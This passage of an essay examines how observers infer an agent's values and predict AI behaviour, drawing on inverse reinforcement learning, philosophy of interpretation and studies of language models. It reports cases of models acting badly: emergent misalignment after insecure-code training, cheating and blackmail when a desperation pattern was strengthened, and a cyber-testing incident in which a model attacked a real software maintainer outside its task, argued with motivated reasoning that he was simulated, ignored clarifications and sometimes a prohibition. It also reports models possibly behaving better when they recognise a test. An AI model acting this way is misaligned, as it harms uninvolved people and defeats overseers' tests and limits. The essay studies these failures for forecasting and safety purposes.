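Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors about how the agent's actions affect its surroundings. A small error in the record of the agent's behaviour can also make an observer's conclusions about its values badly wrong. An agent that is almost indifferent between its options behaves nearly the same as one with the opposite slight preferences, so an observer could easily mistake one for the other.

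These are worst cases. Few people's values resemble enormous loans attached to rooms, and an observer who excluded such reward functions from the start might get much better guarantees. But Skalse and Abate point out that she would have to be sure she had not excluded the true one. Their longer survey, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong decision models led to large errors and more accurate models reduced them. Improving a decision model is therefore worthwhile, even though nobody can make it perfect.

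### Charity and humanity

Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked how anyone could begin to understand a completely unknown language. Suppose a man says the same sentence whenever it rains. He may mean that it is raining, or he may mean that it is sunny and wrongly believe that it is every time. An interpreter needs to know what he believes to work out what he means, and vice versa.

In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson proposed to solve this with the principle of charity. The interpreter should assume, whenever plausible, that the speaker is right by the interpreter's own view of the facts. The interpreter will then take the sentence to be about rain.

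David Lewis extended charity to desires in a 1974 paper with the same title. He imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and wants to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Under Lewis's version of charity, the interpreter credits Karl with the beliefs and desires she thinks he ought to have, which may be those she would have had in his place. Another of his principles requires these beliefs and desires to give Karl good reasons for what he does. Together, the two principles rule out the self-defeating walker and all three pairs in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

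In *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), Richard Grandy objected that charity sometimes leads us to interpret people as right when they are plainly wrong. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man he can see is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. A philosopher with the only martini at the party is in the garden, out of sight. Charity favours interpreting Paul's remark as a true statement about the man in the garden. Under Grandy's alternative, the principle of humanity, the interpreter takes the connections between Paul's beliefs, his desires and the world to be as similar to her own as possible. The glass would have fooled her in his position, so she concludes that it fooled him.

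When an agent is unlike its interpreter, charity is easiest to justify when it concerns beliefs. Davidson argued that an interpreter who cannot find a largely true and consistent set of beliefs in a creature has no reason to think it has beliefs at all. There is also a practical reason to assume that an animal's beliefs are mostly true, because an animal that was usually wrong about where to find food would starve. Bellot and colleagues similarly assume that the medical system has correctly learned what its treatments do.

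This practical reason does not apply to desires, because a creature can be right about its surroundings whatever it wants from them. Lewis's idea of being in Karl's place can allow for a different upbringing. An analyst might decide that she would consider a hilltop sacred if she had grown up as a settler. But it is much less clear what she would want in the place of a creature whose desires come from a different biology, because she would have to give up her own desires to answer.

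Grandy defended the principle of humanity on practical grounds, arguing that people predict others by considering what they themselves would do with the other person's beliefs and desires. An interpretation on which someone reasons very differently from them is therefore of little use. This argument supports simulation only to the extent that the two minds are alike. Someone who expects a forgetful program in a maze to make human mistakes will often expect the wrong ones. Dennett's intentional stance does not require this likeness, but it gives no way to choose between interpretations that predict equally well.

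Lewis believed that if two perfect interpretations of Karl satisfied every known constraint, this would show that philosophers had not yet found all the constraints. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that interpreters need more constraints, which they call normative assumptions, but argue that observation alone cannot supply them. When two interpretations predict different behaviour, as they do at the side passage, an observer can test a constraint that favours one of them. But if the interpretations always predict the same behaviour, no observation can show that she chose the wrong one.

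### Whether the sense of what others want is only human

People routinely judge what others want and when those people are being irrational, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, Armstrong attributes these assumptions to an "empathy module" that is similar in everyone. When people apply it to themselves, their answers roughly match other people's answers about them, so there is an approximate fact about what humans want that most humans accept.

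The same faculty leads people to see motives in the weather and the stock market. Armstrong argues that weakening it would reduce these errors but cause more errors about other people. He concludes that the faculty is a contingent product of human evolution and that logic would not lead every intelligent being to adopt it. He expects that if humans met aliens, each side would misjudge the other's motives, however much information it had.

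One reader objects that people can learn what "wanting" means the way they learn any other word. A new factory worker who hears a colleague say that a machine is "flooping" can, after enough examples, recognise flooping in all but some borderline cases. The reader argues that aliens who saw enough examples of humans wanting to take a walk or to be accepted could learn the concept too, even if their own motives were quite different. Armstrong replies that goals are interpretations people put on an agent, unlike doorknobs, which exist in the world.

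The objection is a good answer to the claim that aliens would misjudge humans however much they knew. With enough examples, aliens could learn to describe human motives as humans do without having the human faculty, much as Danziger's patients learned how much a dentist's drill hurts without having felt pain. But, as the reader accepts, the objection does not refute the theorem, because the examples already contain human judgements about what people want. Humans trying to understand the aliens would also need examples from someone who already knew what the aliens wanted.

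## Predicting what language models will do

A language model is a computer program trained on an enormous amount of human writing to predict how a text continues. Developers train it further to answer questions and, increasingly, to carry out long tasks by itself. Its users constantly have to predict what it will do so they can decide which jobs to give it and how closely to watch it. Because it writes fluent English and gives reasons for what it does, people easily slip into predicting it as they would predict a person. They would probably be less likely to do this with Armstrong's aliens, which would look alien.

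### Generalising from one answer

People judge one another's abilities from small samples. Someone who sees a colleague solve a college physics problem will trust him to do long division, but learn nothing about his knowledge of Japanese literature. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people make such inferences about language models.

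Participants first estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 test tasks, in subjects from law to mathematics, and the researchers collected 18,972 examples. For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people did not revise their estimate, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would change people's minds. The program could find them from the text of the questions, which means that people's inferences followed a regular pattern.

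The study then measured how well various models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. Larger models did better when mistakes mattered little, but when mistakes were serious, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse, because people became overconfident in them after a short interaction.

An example adapted from Vafa and colleagues shows how a more capable model can be worse to use. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who knows the first model's limits asks it 10 arithmetic questions and gets 10 right answers. A user who has seen the second model do multivariable calculus assumes it can do all mathematics, asks it 10 questions of each of the three kinds, and gets 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses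 *c* points, the first model scores 10 and the second scores 20 − 10*c*, so the second is the better choice only if *c* is less than 1.

The user mistakenly relied on a theory of human learners, who rarely master the harder subject without the easier one. The size of the effect in 2024 is a poor guide to its size now, because GPT-4 is long out of date and the participants judged unnamed models from a single answer, whereas regular users see thousands of answers. But the problem can arise with any model whose abilities cluster differently from a person's.

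### Whether there is a point of view to share

Predicting what a model can do is different from predicting what it will choose to do. The philosopher Brittney Currie argues in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT* (2026) that empathy, which people are tempted to use to predict a model's choices, must fail because ChatGPT has no point of view to adopt.

Currie considers several accounts of empathy. On the emotional account, empathising with someone means feeling something like what they feel, and Currie holds that ChatGPT feels nothing. Another requires the observer to understand what an agent values in the particular way the agent values it. Currie's example is Sarah, an environmental activist in California who must choose between staying with her local beach clean-ups and leaving to study environmental law. Someone who understands how Sarah values her home and her cause can see why both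 options attract her. Currie thinks ChatGPT values nothing in this way. It puts "love" and "care" together because the words are related, and has no preference for either.

This goes further than Yudkowsky's claim that people cannot simulate an emotion they have never had, because it implies that there is no emotion to simulate. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI alignment, instead argues that the difficulty arises because much of human understanding depends on shared contexts. If a colleague says she can't face another party, people who have been tired at parties know roughly what she will do on Saturday, but a program that produces the same words may not behave as she would.

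Currie mainly asks whether people's dealings with ChatGPT count as empathy, which is partly meant to help the other agent meet its needs. Predicting an agent's behaviour requires less than empathy in this sense, since Dennett's chess player can predict the computer's next move without supposing that it minds losing. Currie also relies partly on ChatGPT's reports that it does not act out of love or compassion. Such reports are poor evidence either way, because developers train models in how to talk about themselves.

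### Predicting the character

Currie accepts that people can empathise with characters in novels, because a reader can imagine a character's goals from the traits the author has supplied. Defenders of the opposing view think we should treat a language model in roughly the same way. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, propose describing a chatbot as playing a part. It has learned from human writing how people of many kinds talk and act, and its developers then train it to play mainly one of them, a helpful assistant. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defend a similar account in *The persona selection model* (2026). On this account, a forecaster needs only to know the character, and does not have to share any state with the program, much as a reader halfway through a novel can guess what the heroine will do next.

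If this is right, a model's traits should occur in the same combinations as human traits. Betley and colleagues (2025) report an example in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without disclosing them. The model then gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on security. The code was equally insecure in both cases, but only the first kind of training portrays someone who sabotages strangers' programs, and a person like that is probably malicious in other ways too.

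*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026) reports patterns of activity inside one Claude model that corresponded to emotions such as desperation. Strengthening the desperation pattern made the model more likely to cheat or to blackmail someone in tests. "Desperate" is therefore a useful word for predicting what the model will do, as "shy" was for Hebb's keepers, whether or not the model feels anything.

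These results are good evidence that we can predict some of what models do by describing them in human terms. But it is hard to know in advance which character a model will play, even though it is easy to name one afterwards.

Researchers can also agree on how to describe an agent's behaviour without being able to predict it. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used 565 descriptions from research papers to build a shared vocabulary for what AI agents do, with ten main categories that include planning, deciding and reflecting. Two of the researchers labelled 20 new sentences with these categories and agreed closely, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A shared vocabulary makes agents easier to compare, but it does not establish whether an agent that "reflects" a lot will behave differently tomorrow from one that does not.

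### Replaying an attack

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, could break into computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to attack a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

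During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated "personas", so it may have attacked them because it falsely believed they weren't real. If so, correcting that belief should have stopped the attack, just as Maxi would go to the cupboard if somebody told him his chocolate was there.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the incident. When a task involves more text than a model can handle, the model continues from a written summary of its progress. The researchers took such a summary from just before a key step in the attack and replaced its misleading terms with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 clarifications, which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. In some runs, the model continued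 the task on a simulated internet, so that nobody could be harmed. In others, the researchers asked it about the maintainer and about what the test allowed.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. But it did not attack less often, and with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in every one of the 25 runs.

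The researchers then added an instruction not to attack, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues find it concerning that even this did not always work, and at that rate a thousand similar tasks would produce about 120 attacks. The 22 runs in which the model stopped are just as interesting to a forecaster, because one prohibition usually changed the outcome after 16 facts about who the target was had made no difference. In this situation, the model's instructions seem to have predicted its behaviour much better than its knowledge that someone would get hurt. But the researchers added the prohibition to the 16 clarifications, so the experiment does not show what effect the prohibition would have had alone.

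The researchers also replayed the incident with other models. When these models stopped, they typically left the earlier actions against the maintainer in place. A person who realised that he had been attacking a stranger would probably try to undo what he had done, so an observer who took a model's stopping for remorse would have expected it to do the same.

### Why the answers did not predict the attacks

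Asking the model whether an attack would harm anyone may have made it consider something that it otherwise ignored. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, and nobody asks about harm in the middle of a task. Milgram's question similarly drew people's attention to the choice before they told him that they would refuse to give severe shocks.

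Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's training in good behaviour may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not check this, because they lacked information about how the company had trained the model.

They also think Mythos 5 reasoned in a biased way about whether the maintainer was real. For example, it often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI program, although many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as evidence that the environment was artificial, but the year really was 2026. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and the attack therefore acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning", and think the likely motive was to finish the task.

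The one-sidedness of these arguments is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer was real, so good arguments were available only for that conclusion. A fairer test would include a simulated maintainer, to see whether the model argues just as badly that this person is real. Two other findings support the researchers better. Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability does not explain them. As the task went on, it also became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this.

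If the term "motivated reasoning" is right, it is useful for prediction, because it implies that the model's mistakes will favour whatever lets it continue. A forecaster can ask what training rewarded instead of having to imagine wanting to finish the task. Yudkowsky similarly thought biologists should have asked what natural selection rewards. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reach convenient conclusions when these help complete a task, but they describe their evidence for this as relatively indirect.

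The interviews also did not help distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Claude Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, never attacked in the replays, while Mythos 5 attacked in every replay that included all the clarifications. Yet when interviewed, both usually answered that the attack would harm a real person.

Results also depended on the wording of the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked even when they answered that this would harm a real person. When the question was instead whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

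The answers did show that Mythos 5 could recognise the harm when asked about it, so developers probably can't prevent such attacks just by giving it more information about the target.

### What a record of behaviour adds

Järviniemi and colleagues next gave eight models 100 invented cybersecurity tasks, again in simulated environments. They recorded how often each model tried to complete an attack on someone outside the task. They also read each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, to see why it held back when it did.

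| Model | Continued the attack in the replay | Tried to complete an attack in the 100 tasks | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Always | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | Left out of the comparison | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Often | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Often | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Often | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
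| Mythos 5.1 | Often | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | Often | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | Never | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

Mythos 5 was the worst in both experiments, so its record in one would have been a fair guide to the other. This was not true of most other models. Opus 5, for example, often continued the attack in the replay but hardly ever tried to complete one in the new tasks. This is partly because the replay figures include runs in which a model only prepared to attack. The situations also differed, since each model in the replay took over an attack that Mythos 5 had begun, whereas in the new tasks it had to start one itself. A forecaster using a model's record has to decide which of these situations the next case will resemble.

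The reasons a model gives for restraint in one setting seem to predict its behaviour in another about as unreliably as its interview answers do. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both made no attacks in the new tasks, but GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles and Opus 5.5 about scope and harm. We might therefore expect GPT-5.5 to attack once the obstacles were gone, and its behaviour in the replay fits this. However, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also mostly cited scope and harm, and both often attacked in the replay.

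Some models may also have behaved well because they recognised the test. In only 2 per cent of runs, Mythos 5's output mentioned the possibility of an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The outputs of later Anthropic models mentioned it much more often, and those models attacked less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests.

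Recognising a simulation could have the opposite effect, if a model treats an attack on invented people as harmless. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which was true in these tests, so the researchers left it out of the main comparison of replays. But models can be wrong about being in a simulation, and sometimes people mislead them. In four other incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model states that nothing is real, which seems right because Mythos 5 made that statement about a real person.

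### Looking inside the model

Behaviour alone does not easily show whether a model lacks a goal or has it but is bad at reaching it. Arghal and colleagues studied a model that made a detour for a useless key, and tried to separate the two possibilities by also examining the model's internal activity.

The maze experiments used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, and gave it a full view of each maze and the target. Its moves got worse as the mazes grew and the walls became denser. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the target, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to some accidental feature of the layout. In another experiment, one of two equally short routes passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs, whereas an indifferent agent would have done so in about half. It reached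 the target slightly less often than in matching mazes without a key (71 against 76 per cent), but with about 100 runs of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Probes, small programs trained to extract particular facts from the model's internal activity, recovered a rough map of the maze with the approximate positions of the model and the target. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. After the model had written out its reasoning, its activity contained less information about the layout and more about the next move.

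An observer can use a model's internal map to interpret its mistakes. Suppose the model steps into a dead end. If its map includes the wall, the step is a bad choice or a sign of some other goal. If the map omits the wall, the step may be a sensible way to reach the target. The map is also evidence against Currie's claim that such systems have no coherent internal model, at least for mazes, but it is not evidence about whether they have emotions.

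Probes show that information is present but do not prove that the model uses it. The researchers had also told the model where to go, so they did not have to discover its goal. The theorems about inferring reward functions from behaviour do not cover the evidence gained by looking inside a model, but someone must still decide which internal pattern counts as a goal and which as a belief or a habit.

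### Asking a model to predict itself

The questions in the replays were about the maintainer and the limits of the test, not what the model would do. A model's prediction of its own behaviour might draw on information about its tendencies that outsiders can get only by watching it.

Binder and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict simple features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether an answer would favour a short-term or a long-term option. A model trained this way predicted itself better than a second model that had been trained on the first one's actual behaviour. When further training changed the first model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. This is good evidence of some self-knowledge, but the method failed on more complex tasks.

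In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) found no such advantage. They asked 21 models about grammar and word choice, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than its similarity to other models would predict. The two results are compatible, because Binder's models had been trained to predict their own behaviour and these had not.

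Both experiments concerned short answers, but an attack develops over many steps. The replays would be a good way to test self-prediction on a longer task. Researchers could ask Mythos 5 what it would do next, ask another model that had studied its past runs, and compare both forecasts with what Mythos 5 then did. They should also include the simplest forecast, that Mythos 5 will do what it did last time. With all 16 clarifications in place and no instruction to stop, that forecast would have been right in every run.
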